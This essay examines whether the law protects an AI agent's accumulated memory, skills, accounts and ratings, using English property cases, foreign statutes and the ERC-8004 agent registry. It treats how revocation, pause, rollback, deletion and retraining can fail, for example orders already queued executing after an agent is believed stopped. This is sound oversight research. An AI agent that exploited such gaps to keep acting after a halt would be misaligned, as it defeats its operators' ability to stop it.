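# Legal interests in the accumulated state of AI agents, and their effect on shutting agents down

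## What an agent accumulates and what shutting it down involves

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or placing an order, and other software carries them out. Developers have usually built agents to finish one task and then reset. Some agents now work for the same person or business for months and build up records of past dealings, saved procedures, access rights and sometimes a public rating. Whatever an agent carries from one task to the next is called its persistent state. Some of this state is worth money to the people who use it, which raises the questions of whether the law protects it, for whom, and how such protection would affect people's ability to stop, change or undo an agent, for instance after it has exceeded its authority. Legal writers have mostly addressed these questions separately.

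### The model and the agent

A model consists of weights, the numbers fixed by training, and one set of weights usually serves many customers at once. Using the model almost never changes them. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, explain that a model seems to remember because the application resends its notes to the model with each new message. The application typically keeps what it needs for later in searchable storage, much like a customer database. An engineer can find, copy or correct an entry there much more easily than a single fact inside the weights.

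Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, makes the same distinction from an engineering perspective. A model alone maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing. An agent runs that model in a continuing loop of observing, reasoning and acting, and accumulates state as it goes. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole system as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*). *M* is the model, and *H* is the harness, the software around the model that supplies memory, tools, credentials and retries. *E* is the environment in which the model acts, and *U* is the person or institution that delegates authority to it. They cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose developers found that the design of the interface between model and computer materially shaped its behaviour. Someone who values a particular agent therefore values a combination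 of parts, and much of what distinguishes that agent lies outside the model.

The division also determines where a person can intervene. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. That program is conventional software, so an operator can halt it by closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever text the model produces.

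### What accumulates, and where it sits

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, gives the fullest inventory of what an agent accumulates. It defines an always-on agent as one that keeps an identity across sessions, owns durable state that it can change, and uses that state in later actions. An agent that runs only once a day can meet this definition.

Memory, the most familiar part of what an agent accumulates, includes logs of what happened, facts extracted from those logs and preferences that users have expressed. It is kept in databases or plain files outside the weights. Users may not know what it contains. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries in which the system had created 96% silently and without the user's authorisation.

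Skills are saved procedures, scripts or instructions that the agent reuses. A wrong skill is more dangerous than a wrong fact because the agent carries it out with whatever tools it controls. Task records list open commitments, deadlines and half-finished steps so the agent can resume after an interruption. Permissions and credentials, such as the digital keys to an account, also persist and can outlast the consent that justified them.

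Ding and colleagues put messages sent, payments made and orders placed in a separate class, as consequences of the agent's state that now sit in other people's systems. Their inventory does not include reputation, which also belongs outside the agent because a marketplace or other third party keeps the ratings and history that strangers use to decide how far to trust the agent.

The survey also formally describes a single item of state as a record *s* = ⟨*v*, *a*, *c*, *m*, *p*, *r*, *k*, *τ*⟩. Here *v* is the content, *a* is the authority that lets it influence an action, *c* is the scope that limits which users and tasks it may serve, and *m* specifies whether it can change. The chain of sources is *p*, and *r* links the item to the decisions it influenced. The type *k* marks it as evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment, and *τ* is the time. Most memory systems represent only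 *v* explicitly. The content is presumably what a customer would pay for, but an engineer needs *p* and *r* to remove a bad entry without damaging good ones, so an agent can hold a great deal of valuable state that nobody can repair cleanly.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler uses a purchasing agent hosted on a provider's servers. The agent has 14 months of memory about suppliers, prices and delivery problems, 40 skill files, and a marketplace rating based on 2,300 orders. A false supplier record entered its memory in month 9, but nobody noticed until month 14. The last saved copy without the false record dates from the end of month 8, so restoring it would discard six months of accumulated state.

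### Five ways to stop or correct an agent

"Shutting down" an agent can mean several quite different acts.

| Act | What it leaves intact | What it destroys or alters |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation: withdrawing credentials and authority to act | Memory, skills, task records, outside rating | The old credentials, which their issuer can replace |
| Pause: stopping the agent from running, with its state kept | All stored state | Nothing directly, though deadlines pass in the meantime |
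| Rollback: restoring an earlier saved copy | State up to the date of the copy; outside rating | Memory, skills and task records added since |
| Deletion: destroying state beyond recovery | Weights, outside rating, orders and payments already made | Memory, skills and task records |
| Retraining: changing or replacing the weights | Stored memory and skill files | The behaviour of this agent, and usually of others on the same weights |

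Revocation and pause stop an agent without destroying its accumulated state, while rollback, deletion and retraining each destroy or alter something that a person may claim. A legal interest in that state therefore need not prevent an emergency stop. Conflict is more likely over what happens to the agent afterwards.

Revocation has the longest legal history of the five. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it as the way a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, ends the relationship at common law. The paper proposes an architecture in which revocation invalidates every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents, and does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. Ordinary systems provide weaker revocation. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give a counterexample in which an agent has already queued a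 message and made a reservation with an outside service. The operator then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. All three signals are genuine, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a binding act.

Their remedy begins with a "cut", which stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant. Each outside service then installs a fence, which makes it refuse actions that rely on that grant, and the operator accounts for every message still in transit. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate" and does not count as success. In their tests, an already scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after a cut without a fence, but a cut and a fence together blocked it. The suite has only 17 cases and no live providers, so it shows that the gap exists but provides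 little evidence of how often it matters. For the wholesaler, the gap could mean that an order goes out after everyone believes the agent has stopped.

Who can pause an agent depends on which part of the system is halted. Perez identifies at least six sites where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. The model provider typically controls the model and the servers running it, and the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work, controls the tool interfaces. Halting one site can leave activity running at another, and no halt recalls a message or payment already sent. Little public information exists about how well deployed products handle these problems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has a field for emergency stop and shutdown controls, but Perez,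 citing the index's review of thirty systems, reports that developers disclose almost nothing about them.

A good pause also depends on keeping the agent separate from the process that runs it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design that distinguishes an agent's lasting identity from its running instance, so that the agent can restart without losing its authority or audit history. The design lists pausing, revoking, terminating and clearing away leftovers as separate operations, and requires termination to produce a final record of the agent's state. The law rarely requires this much. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in seven, none of which fully specifies what a stop must preserve.

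Rollback is the least developed of the five. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded offer any form of it, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. That count combines three operations. One restores the agent's internal records. Another compensates for a half-finished task, for example by cancelling a booking that the rest of the plan no longer needs. The third, and hardest, reverses an effect in the outside world, such as a completed payment, and is even rarer. Restoring an old copy can also cause new harm, because the agent may repeat an earlier request in a slightly different form, and the outside service will treat it as a second order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports the view of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that being able to stop an agent is not enough without ways to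 reverse its impact.

Deleting an entry from an agent's memory often blocks only one way of retrieving a fact, because the fact may survive in summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and skills that the agent derived from it. Some systems only lower the priority of old entries, which the right query can still retrieve. Ding and colleagues also note that erasure conflicts directly with record-keeping, since a log that nobody can alter is excellent for audit but makes it impossible to comply with a request to erase.

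Retraining, by contrast, changes the weights and leaves the notes as they were. It may still affect how useful the notes are, since a skill file that works well with one model may work less well with its successor. This is an inference from the SWE-agent finding, which concerned a change of interface rather than of model, but it follows if performance depends on the model, interface and notes together.

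### Which act would cure the purchasing agent

Revoking the purchasing agent's authority would stop further orders, except any already in a queue. But it would leave the false supplier record in place, so the fault would return when the authority was restored. A pause has the same limitation. Retraining would give the agent a different model but leave the record unchanged. A better model might detect something odd about the supplier, but this couldn't be relied on, and the change would also affect other customers who don't have the problem.

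Deleting the whole memory would remove the false record, but it would also erase the rest of the 14 months of memory. Rolling back to the end of month 8 would remove the record and lose only the last six months, including any skill files written in that time. Neither would recover money already paid to the false supplier or change the marketplace rating, which may partly reflect orders that relied on the false record.

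The most attractive remedy is a narrow deletion that removes the false record and everything derived from it. Ding and colleagues describe a method that withdraws every entry descended from a bad source and restores only those that pass a fresh check. In the work they cite, it cut exposure to invalid memories to nearly zero. But the method needs a record of which entries came from which, and ordinary summarising tends to destroy that record. Without it, the provider cannot show that a narrow deletion has worked. The provider might then insist on rollback, while the wholesaler, which stands to lose six months of supplier knowledge, might prefer to risk a partial repair.

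### Property, contract and two kinds of protection

Whether the wholesaler could prevent the rollback depends partly on what kind of right it has. A contractual right binds only the other party to the contract, here the provider, whereas a property right is a right in a thing and holds against everyone, including a buyer of the provider's business or a stranger who copies the files.

The standard account of how the law protects a right comes from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. They begin with the entitlement, the law's decision about which of two conflicting parties should prevail. Without such a decision the stronger party wins, and for a hosted agent that is probably whoever controls the servers. The law must then choose how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price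 the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent by paying a value set by a court or other public body. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it.

The term "property rule" describes a remedy, not the kind of thing protected, so these labels are easy to misread. A court could protect a contractual right with an injunction (an order to do or not do something), and it could award the owner of a thing only money. Calabresi and Melamed use a house as their example. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government can take the house by eminent domain and pay for it, and the owner cannot validly sell it while drunk or incompetent.

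If a property rule protected the agent's last six months of memory, the wholesaler could obtain an injunction against the rollback, and the provider would have to negotiate. Under a liability rule, the provider could go ahead but would owe compensation. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986), an article in the Yale Law Journal, describes the liability rule's advantage as removing the need to negotiate beforehand, which matters when bargaining is costly. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a commentary on the blog TOTM, associates injunctions with cases where value is hard to set in advance and bargaining is cheap, and liability rules with the reverse. An agent's memory fits neither description well, because its value is hard to set, which favours an injunction, but a provider facing a dangerous fault may have no time to bargain, which favours compensation. As with the house,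 the rule might depend on the other party, so that the wholesaler could block a competitor from copying the memory but could only claim compensation from a provider that rolls it back to remove a fault.

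## Whether memory and skills can be property

English law is a useful test of whether the wholesaler could have a property right in those six months of memory, because Parliament legislated on digital property in December 2025 and the Court of Appeal ruled on virtual goods six weeks later. No reported English case seems to concern an AI agent's memory, so the answer has to come from cases about things such as bitcoin, game currency, an exam paper and a magazine's subscriber list.

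### The English tests

Courts usually start from *National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth*, a 1965 decision of the House of Lords. A husband had left his wife, and the House had to decide whether she could stay in the family home against the claim of a bank that had lent money on it. Lord Wilberforce set four criteria for a right to count as property: it must be definable, identifiable by third parties, capable of being taken over by them, and permanent or stable to some degree. The wife's right failed because it was a personal claim against her husband and did not bind the bank.

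These criteria exclude less than one might expect. In *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026), a case about virtual goods, the Court of Appeal remarked that a melting ice lolly or a burning match is permanent enough to be property.

The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, proposed a stricter test. It said a digital asset should also be rivalrous, meaning that one person's use or consumption of it necessarily prejudices someone else's. A recipe is not rivalrous, because many people can use it at once. The Commission also said the asset should exist independently of persons and of the legal system. Bitcoin meets both requirements, because someone who spends a coin cannot spend it again, and the network's software enforces this regardless of the law.

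The idea that code can be property predates bitcoin. In "Virtual Property", a 2005 article in the Boston University Law Review, Joshua Fairfield argued that programmers had designed some code to behave like land or goods. Such code was rivalrous, meaning that one person's control of it excluded others. It also persisted when its user switched off the computer, and other people could interact with it. Fairfield's examples included web addresses, email accounts and objects in virtual worlds. He wanted courts to apply ordinary property rules to them rather than leave everything to operators' licence terms. A long-running agent persists and interacts with others in much this sense, so the difficult question is whether it is rivalrous.

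Until recently, a further obstacle was English law's traditional division of personal property into things in possession, which someone can physically hold, and things in action, which are rights that someone enforces by suing, such as debts. Some things, such as bitcoin, are neither. Under section 1 of the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, that alone no longer prevents a thing from being property. The Act received Royal Assent on 2 December 2025 and came into force the same day (Yang, 2025, *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*). Yang calls section 1 an "unlocking provision", since it permits courts to recognise a third category of property without listing what belongs in it. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* confirms that the courts are to work out the category's boundaries and the rights that go with it. The Act therefore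 removes the objection that an agent's memory fits neither old category, but not the objection that anyone can copy it.

### Game gold in *R v Lakeman*

Old School RuneScape is an online role-playing game run by Jagex. Players earn gold pieces through tasks such as woodcutting and mining. They can also buy a £6 bond from Jagex and trade it in the game for about 13 million gold pieces, which might otherwise take 15 hours to earn. Jagex forbids players to sell gold for real money, but many do, at less than half the price of getting it through a bond. Prosecutors allege that Andrew Lakeman, a content developer at Jagex, got into 68 players' accounts, took about 705 billion gold pieces and sold them. Jagex put the gold's trading value at £543,123.

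Before any trial, the Crown Court judge ruled that nobody could steal the gold because it was not property. He accepted that it met the four Ainsworth criteria but held that it was not rivalrous, because each piece was the same as any other, the supply was infinite, and new players could grow rich without taking anything from existing ones. In his view, the gold was closer to "pure information", which the law of theft does not cover.

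The Court of Appeal reversed this in January 2026. The judges observed that paper clips are also identical and manufacturers can make any number of them, yet each paper clip is property. The deciding factor was that when one player spends a gold piece, nobody else can use that piece. The judges also distinguished the gold from the data representing it, because someone who copied the relevant code from Jagex's servers to another computer would not get any gold.

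The defence also argued that a player's gold could not be property because Jagex's terms allowed the company to cap or delete gold at any time. This argument bears directly on hosted agents. The judges compared the player to someone who hires a car under a contract the owner can end at will. Until the owner ends it, the hirer's use of the car still excludes everyone else's.

The binding part of the decision is narrower than this reasoning suggests. It concerns the Theft Act 1968, which defines property to include "other intangible property", and the judges held that civil-law tests do not determine what those words cover. Illegal drugs, for example, can be stolen even though no civil court would enforce a dealer's claim to them. The judges added that gold pieces also met the Ainsworth criteria and the Law Commission's definition of rivalrousness. Because the decision did not depend on those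 remarks, a civil court may find them persuasive but need not follow them. *Is virtual currency real property?*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the case has no direct consequences for companies running free-to-play games.

Lakeman applied to the UK Supreme Court for permission to appeal on 27 March 2026, according to the court's case page, *R v Lakeman* (2026). Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* reports that the court refused, so the Court of Appeal's ruling stands. That ruling settled a point of law and did not decide whether Lakeman did what the prosecutors allege.

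Some lawyers think the Court of Appeal went too far. The Solicitors Journal's *Digital property law risks overreach after 2025 Act* argues that the Ainsworth criteria are circular, because a thing is property if others can take it over, but whether they can take it over in law depends on whether it is property. The article also says the judges confused control with rivalrousness. A password gives a player control, which comes in degrees, but rivalrousness does not. On this view, a player's gold is only an entry in a database that Jagex can rewrite, and it depends on Jagex's platform and licences to exist. If a password were enough, email accounts would be property too, and the article cites *Fairstar Heavy Transport v Adkins* (2013) as a failed attempt to make them so.

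TechnoLlama's *If Runescape gold is property* (2026), a post on a technology law blog, defends the judgment as well reasoned and praises its separation of the asset from the code. The Law Commission's position was also less settled than the critics suggest. It took the provisional view that in-game assets would fail its tests, but its final report left open the argument that they could pass.

Much of this disagreement depends on whom the holder is trying to exclude. Gold works like cash between players, but a player cannot exclude Jagex, which can create, move or erase it. A business whose agent runs on a provider's servers is in the same position, so *Lakeman* is encouraging if a thief takes over its account but of little use if the provider wants to roll the agent back.

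### Why copyable information usually fails

The law treats a gold piece very differently from a note recording that a supplier delivers late in December. The gold piece is valuable because nobody else has it, while the note is valuable for its information, which a second reader can get just as well from a copy.

The leading case is *Oxford v Moss* (1979). A student took an exam paper, read it and put it back. Prosecutors could not readily charge him with stealing the paper, since he had not meant to keep it, so they charged him with stealing the confidential information in it. The court held that the information was not property. In *Lakeman*, the Court of Appeal explained that knowledge exists in a person's head whether or not anyone records it, and that sharing it does not deprive that person of it. The judges applied the same reasoning to knowledge that someone builds up over time in a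 skilled field. They quoted an Australian judge, Latham CJ, who had written that a person with "a richly stored mind" does not thereby own property.

Only the second ground of this ruling applies to agents' memory and skills, because an agent's memory sits in files outside anyone's head. In a more relevant passage, the judges reasoned that the data behind the gold, unlike the gold itself, was not rivalrous, and that any value it had as data depended on intellectual property law. They also quoted the Law Commission's view that most digital files are "very unlikely to satisfy the existing requirements" for property.

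In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to a commercial dispute. A company that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its fees. A garage can keep a car until the repair bill is paid, under a right called a lien. The court held that nobody can have such a lien over electronic data, because it requires possession and nobody can physically possess data. By the same reasoning, a provider owed money could not claim such a lien over an agent's memory, though its contract might let it suspend access.

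New Zealand's Supreme Court took the opposite view of files in *R v Dixon* (2015). A bar worker had copied security footage of a visiting rugby player and tried to sell it. The court held that the digital files were property under a computer crime statute because people could identify, value and transfer them, and because they had a physical presence on the storage medium. The judges in *Lakeman* found *Dixon* unhelpful, partly because the New Zealand court had treated digital information as if it were tangible. *Dixon* is still the best authority for arguing that a memory file is property.

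The rivalrousness test also fits the harm in the wholesaler's case poorly. The test concerns what happens when somebody else uses a thing, but the wholesaler fears that the provider will destroy the only copy. That loss would be total even if someone could easily have copied the file beforehand. A court might someday give weight to this. English courts have not had to so far, because their cases concerned people who took or withheld information.

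### Four parts of an agent

The following table applies the tests to four things that someone might claim. The last column is an inference from the authorities above.

| Thing claimed | Ainsworth criteria | Rivalrous? | Likely position in English civil law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Mostly met, though its edges may be unclear | No | Probably not property |
| Skill file | Met | No | Probably not property |
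| Hosted agent account | Met if the account is transferable | Perhaps, if only one person can control it | Arguable |
| Weights | Met | No | Probably not property |

A memory file has a name and a location, and its holder can send it to someone else. Its boundaries are less clear because facts spread into summaries and skills. But it fails to qualify as property mainly because a copy is as useful as the original.

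In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent framework that keeps its accumulated knowledge in plain text files, which the user and the agent can both edit. They write that this gives the user "absolute ownership" of the knowledge. This reasonably describes practical control, since the user can open, move and back up the files without anyone's permission, but in law the user's clearest property is the disc that holds them. Owning the disc still gives some protection. If the wholesaler kept the files on its own computer, a provider that broke in to delete them would probably commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and the wholesaler would not have to prove that the files were property.

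**A skill file** is, if anything, harder to claim as property, because developers routinely share skills by copying them. Its value would not be enough to make it property, since English law does not treat recipes or business methods as property merely because they can be worth a great deal. Zhu and colleagues cite tests showing that the software around a model (the harness) can be valuable. The software company LangChain raised the share of tasks completed from 52.8% to 66.5% by improving only the harness, though that gain covers the whole harness and not skills alone.

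**A hosted agent account** has the best chance of counting as property. Like game gold, it is distinct from the data behind it. It is the ability to direct a particular agent, with its credentials and its standing with suppliers. If the wholesaler transferred the account to another firm and lost access, the other firm would gain what the wholesaler lost. Much would depend on how the provider had built the service. If a customer could duplicate the agent with one click, or if ten employees could direct it at once, the account would look less like game gold and more like a shared document. The critics' point about email accounts also applies, as does the Law Commission's concern about assets that exist only through an operator's licence.

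*Fairstar* suggests that a customer may not need to establish a property right. The company in that case wanted emails held by its former chief executive. It obtained access on appeal because he had acted as its agent, and a principal is entitled to see the records of business done on its behalf. The court did not have to decide whether the emails were property.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to avoid the difficulty by entering agents in an independent register. The paper argues that a registered agent would meet all four Ainsworth criteria, since the register would define it, let others identify it, record its transfer and keep the entry in existence. Its holder would also have enforceable rights against the registry and the other parties to the agent's legal documents, so a court could treat the registered agent as an ordinary thing in action. The proposal depends on the wording of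 those documents. The holder's rights would cover the registered object, which need not include every note in the agent's memory.

**Weights** are easy to define, and a digital fingerprint identifies an exact version. But copying them doesn't affect the original, and the owner of a closed model relies on secrecy, access controls and contracts. A customer such as the wholesaler has an even weaker claim, because it never holds the weights. If retraining made its skill files less useful, its complaint would be about the service it had bought.

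### Scotland, the United States, Australia and China

The *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026* makes rivalrousness a statutory requirement for digital assets. A digital asset must arise from an electronic system that keeps an immutable record of transactions and uses it to ensure that someone who transfers or spends the asset cannot do so again. The asset must also exist independently of the legal system. This definition has been in force since 1 July 2026, according to the official text of section 1, *Meaning of digital asset* (2026). An ordinary memory file or agent account would fall outside it, because the provider's database has no such record. Under the Act, whoever controls a digital asset is also presumed to own it. Control means the ability to start a transfer within the system, so if the definition ever covered a hosted agent, the presumption might favour the provider.

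In the United States, Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states can adopt, covers "controllable electronic records". *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that 33 states and the District of Columbia have enacted Article 12. To control a record, a person must have the power to enjoy substantially all of its benefit, to exclude others from that benefit and to transfer that power. A buyer who takes control in good faith can generally take the record free of earlier claims. The Solicitors Journal article argues that game currency would not qualify. An agent's memory seems even less likely to qualify, because its holder cannot stop copies from being useful to others.

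The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, may soon rule on a related question in *Poulton v Conrad*, which concerns whether bitcoin is property and whether its owner can sue in conversion, the civil claim against someone who wrongly takes or deals with another person's goods. Accounts of the Tasmanian decision under appeal differ. Cornwalls' *The Full Court of an Australian State Supreme Court Speaks* (2025) reports that the Tasmanian court recognised a third class of intangible property that people can possess. Neil Foster's *Conversion of Bitcoin* (2025) explains that two of the three judges dismissed the appeal because nobody had fully argued the point at trial, and that only Estcourt J went on to hold that bitcoin can be the subject of conversion. If Foster is right, the decision is weaker authority than its supporters suggest. The High Court's case page, *Poulton v. Conrad*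 (2026), lists both the property question and the procedural one among the issues on appeal. The court heard the case on 13 August 2026, and its judgment was still pending in November, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

Article 127 of China's Civil Code expressly mentions virtual property, but provides only that where other laws protect data and online virtual property, those laws apply. Chinese courts had begun to protect game items well before the Code took effect in 2021. In 2003 a Beijing court ordered the operator of the game Red Moon to restore virtual items that a player, Li Hongchen, had lost to a hacker. A customer might want a similar order after an operator mistakenly deletes an agent's state. But the Red Moon case dealt with a third party's theft, and the order did not stop an operator from removing something for safety reasons.

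### Protection for the contents

Several kinds of intellectual property and related rights can apply to the contents of an agent's memory and skill files, even if the files fail the property tests and nobody owns them as such.

Copyright covers text and code that reflect an author's own creative choices. Any of the 40 skill files that the wholesaler's staff wrote probably qualify, but files that the agent wrote are more doubtful. In the United States, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, as enacted, gives copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the necessary arrangements, but lawyers disagree about whether such works can meet the modern test of originality. Copyright does not protect facts, whoever wrote them down, so a competitor could learn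 from the memory that a supplier delivers late and use that knowledge without infringing, provided it did not copy the wording.

Trade secret law suits the wholesaler's memory better. In the EU and the UK, information qualifies if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Notes about suppliers' prices and failures could easily meet this test, whether a person or an agent wrote them. The third condition is the most likely to fail, because a wholesaler that let its agent repeat one supplier's prices to another would have trouble arguing that it had guarded them. Trade secret law can also protect the weights of a closed model until the company publishes them.

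The EU has a separate database right, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The right lasts 15 years and protects a database whose maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that investment in creating data does not count. An agent's memory could contain both obtained and created data. Supplier details that the agent gathered from elsewhere count as obtained, while the record of its own 2,300 orders looks more like data the wholesaler's business created.

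All three rights restrict copying, use or disclosure, and none is designed to prevent destruction. If a provider erased six months of notes, the wholesaler would have little ground for complaint under these rights, because the provider would not have published the notes or used them to compete. The rights would matter much more if the provider gave the notes to another customer, or if a former employee took them to a rival.

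### What a property label would add

If a court accepted that an agent account was property, the wholesaler would gain most against people it had no contract with. It could pursue someone who took over the account, and perhaps a third party who later bought it. SHMA's *Property Digital Assets Act 2025 explained* lists other areas where property status matters, including security for loans, trusts, insolvency and inheritance. If a provider becomes insolvent, property it holds for a customer can stay out of the pool that its creditors share. A customer with only a contractual claim usually has to join the other creditors and may recover very little.

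Treating something as property does not give its owner every remedy that the owner of a physical object has. In *Yuen v Li*, decided by the High Court in March 2026, the claimant alleged the theft of about 2,323 bitcoin worth between £160 million and £180 million. According to DLA Piper's *Conversion and Cryptoassets* (2026), the judge accepted that bitcoin is property and that owners can still bring proprietary claims. However, he refused to extend conversion or trespass to goods to bitcoin because both depend on physical possession. Bitcoin owners therefore cannot rely on conversion, which does not normally require proof that the defendant knew the goods belonged to someone else. Reed Smith's *English High Court rules on limits of tort law in digital asset recovery* says that changing this rule would most likely require a statute.

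The remaining option is equity, the branch of English law that deals with trusts and with remedies such as injunctions. Bolger (2026), in *Bitcoin, equity & the death of conversion*, suggests that equity may become the main way the law handles digital assets. Treating an agent's memory and skills as property would strengthen an application for an injunction against their planned deletion, but a court could still decide that money was an adequate remedy.

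The property label also would not cancel the provider's contractual powers. A hired car remains useful property in the hirer's hands until the owner exercises a right to take it back. If the provider's terms were like Jagex's, the wholesaler might be able to recover its agent account from a thief but have no legal grounds to object when the provider restored the copy from month 8.

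## Reputation and agent identities recorded on blockchains

If the wholesaler retired its purchasing agent, it could keep a copy of every memory and skill file and still lose the value of the agent's rating. That rating is based on 2,300 orders, and the marketplace records it under one account. If the wholesaler loaded the same files into a new agent with a new account, that agent would work much as before, but suppliers would see no history.

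A rating is useful to suppliers because the wholesaler cannot write it. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent built to last for months, and argue that a lasting identity lets others rely on a track record instead of the agent's own claims. But it can be hard to say which agent the record describes, because agents can copy themselves, split and merge (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). If the wholesaler ran two copies of its agent, both would have the full memory, and the marketplace would have to decide which, if either, kept the rating.

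### Goodwill, accounts and domain names

English law has long treated a business's reputation with its customers as a form of property called goodwill. In a 1901 tax case, *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Muller*, Lord Macnaghten described it as "the attractive force which brings in custom". A business can sell its goodwill and can sue a rival that trades under its name. But goodwill cannot exist apart from the business that earned it, so the wholesaler could not sell its agent's rating on its own as goodwill. The claim would be stronger for an agent that sells, because the wholesaler's agent is a buyer and its rating attracts suppliers rather than customers. Even for a selling agent, the law of goodwill mainly prevents deception and would not require a marketplace to keep a rating online.

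American courts have dealt more directly with online accounts. Hayley Paige Gutman, a designer at the bridalwear company JLM Couture, opened an Instagram account in 2012, shortly after starting work there. It had over a million followers by January 2022, according to Schwimmer Legal's *JLM Couture v Hailey Paige Gutman*, and both sides claimed it. The trial court devised a six-factor test, under which it gave JLM control. In January 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that test and held that courts should treat an account like any other property, first identifying the original owner and then checking whether ownership was validly transferred.

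Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Courts Still Have No Clue How to Determine Who Owns Social Media* (2024) criticizes the appeal judges for not explaining how to identify the original owner. The judges said that if Gutman had opened the accounts for personal use, later business use would not change who owned them. The trial court then ruled for Gutman. She kept the accounts in a settlement that also covered trademarks and cost her $263,000. A similar dispute could arise if an employee registers an agent on a marketplace in their own name. The judges also said that rights in an account can differ from rights in the content posted on it. By the same reasoning, one party could own an agent's marketplace account while another owned the agent's files.

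Dechert's *Ownership of Social Media Accounts* (2024) cites two earlier bankruptcy rulings as conflicting, though they differed more in their tests than in their results. In *CTLI* (2015), a Texas court held that a reorganised gun shop owned the Facebook and Twitter accounts that its former owner had run. In the 2023 Bang Energy case, a Florida court held that the drinks company owned its Instagram, TikTok and X accounts (Gallick and Rubin, *Second Circuit Holds That Traditional Principles of Property Law Apply*, 2024).

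All three disputes were between people who wanted to use an account, so none decided what a user can demand from the platform. Platforms' terms usually give users few rights over their accounts. Instagram forbids users to sell or transfer accounts, and eBay forbids them to transfer an account and its feedback without eBay's consent. Marketplaces have a good reason for such rules, since the buyer of a rated account could exploit trust that somebody else had earned.

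Domain names are easier to transfer, and the European Court of Human Rights has treated them more generously. In *Paeffgen v Germany* (2007), German courts had ordered a company to give up domain names that infringed other people's rights. The European Court accepted that the company's exclusive right to use the names was a "possession" under the European Convention, because the company could sell them, rent them out or carry advertising on them. The company still lost, because the orders were a proportionate way to protect others. A rating that its holder cannot sell or rent out is less likely to count as a possession, and the Convention binds states rather than private marketplaces.

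### How ERC-8004 records an agent

A blockchain can give an agent an identity that its holder can transfer without a platform's consent. A blockchain is a public ledger kept by many computers, so no single operator can rewrite it. Programs stored on it, called smart contracts, can issue tokens, and whoever holds a token's private key can transfer it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard way to register AI agents on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. The standard went live on 29 January 2026.

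Its identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token links to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. The reputation registry stores reviews under the agent's number. Each review has a numerical value and can include labels for what the value measures and a link to a longer file. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026.

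An earlier revision of the *ERC-8004* standard (Ethereum Improvement Proposals) required an agent's owner or operator to authorise each reviewer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version now in use dropped this requirement, so anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can post a review.

| Part | Who can transfer or change it | Who can erase it |
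|---|---|---|
| Identity token | Its holder, or someone the holder authorises | Nobody can erase its history |
| Link to the registration file | The holder or an authorised operator | They can replace it, but old links stay in the ledger |
| Review | The reviewer can mark it as revoked, and anyone can add a response | Nobody |
| Memory and skill files | Whoever controls the storage | Whoever controls the storage |

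When the holder sells the token, the registry clears the old payment address but keeps the reviews under the same number, so they pass to the buyer. The buyer can then link the token to a different agent. ERC-8004 therefore lets someone sell a reputation without the memory, skills or model behind it, whereas goodwill law keeps a reputation with the business that earned it.

Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations and more than 150,000 reviews in the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

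Most of the reviews are unreliable. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% came without proof of a payment or a link to a task. The researchers also traced where each reviewer's first funds came from and grouped reviewers with a common source. This flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated. Removing their reviews would leave 86.8% of rated agents there with none. Shared funding is indirect evidence of coordination, since unrelated people may get money from the same source, but the lack of payment records is another reason to doubt the reviews.

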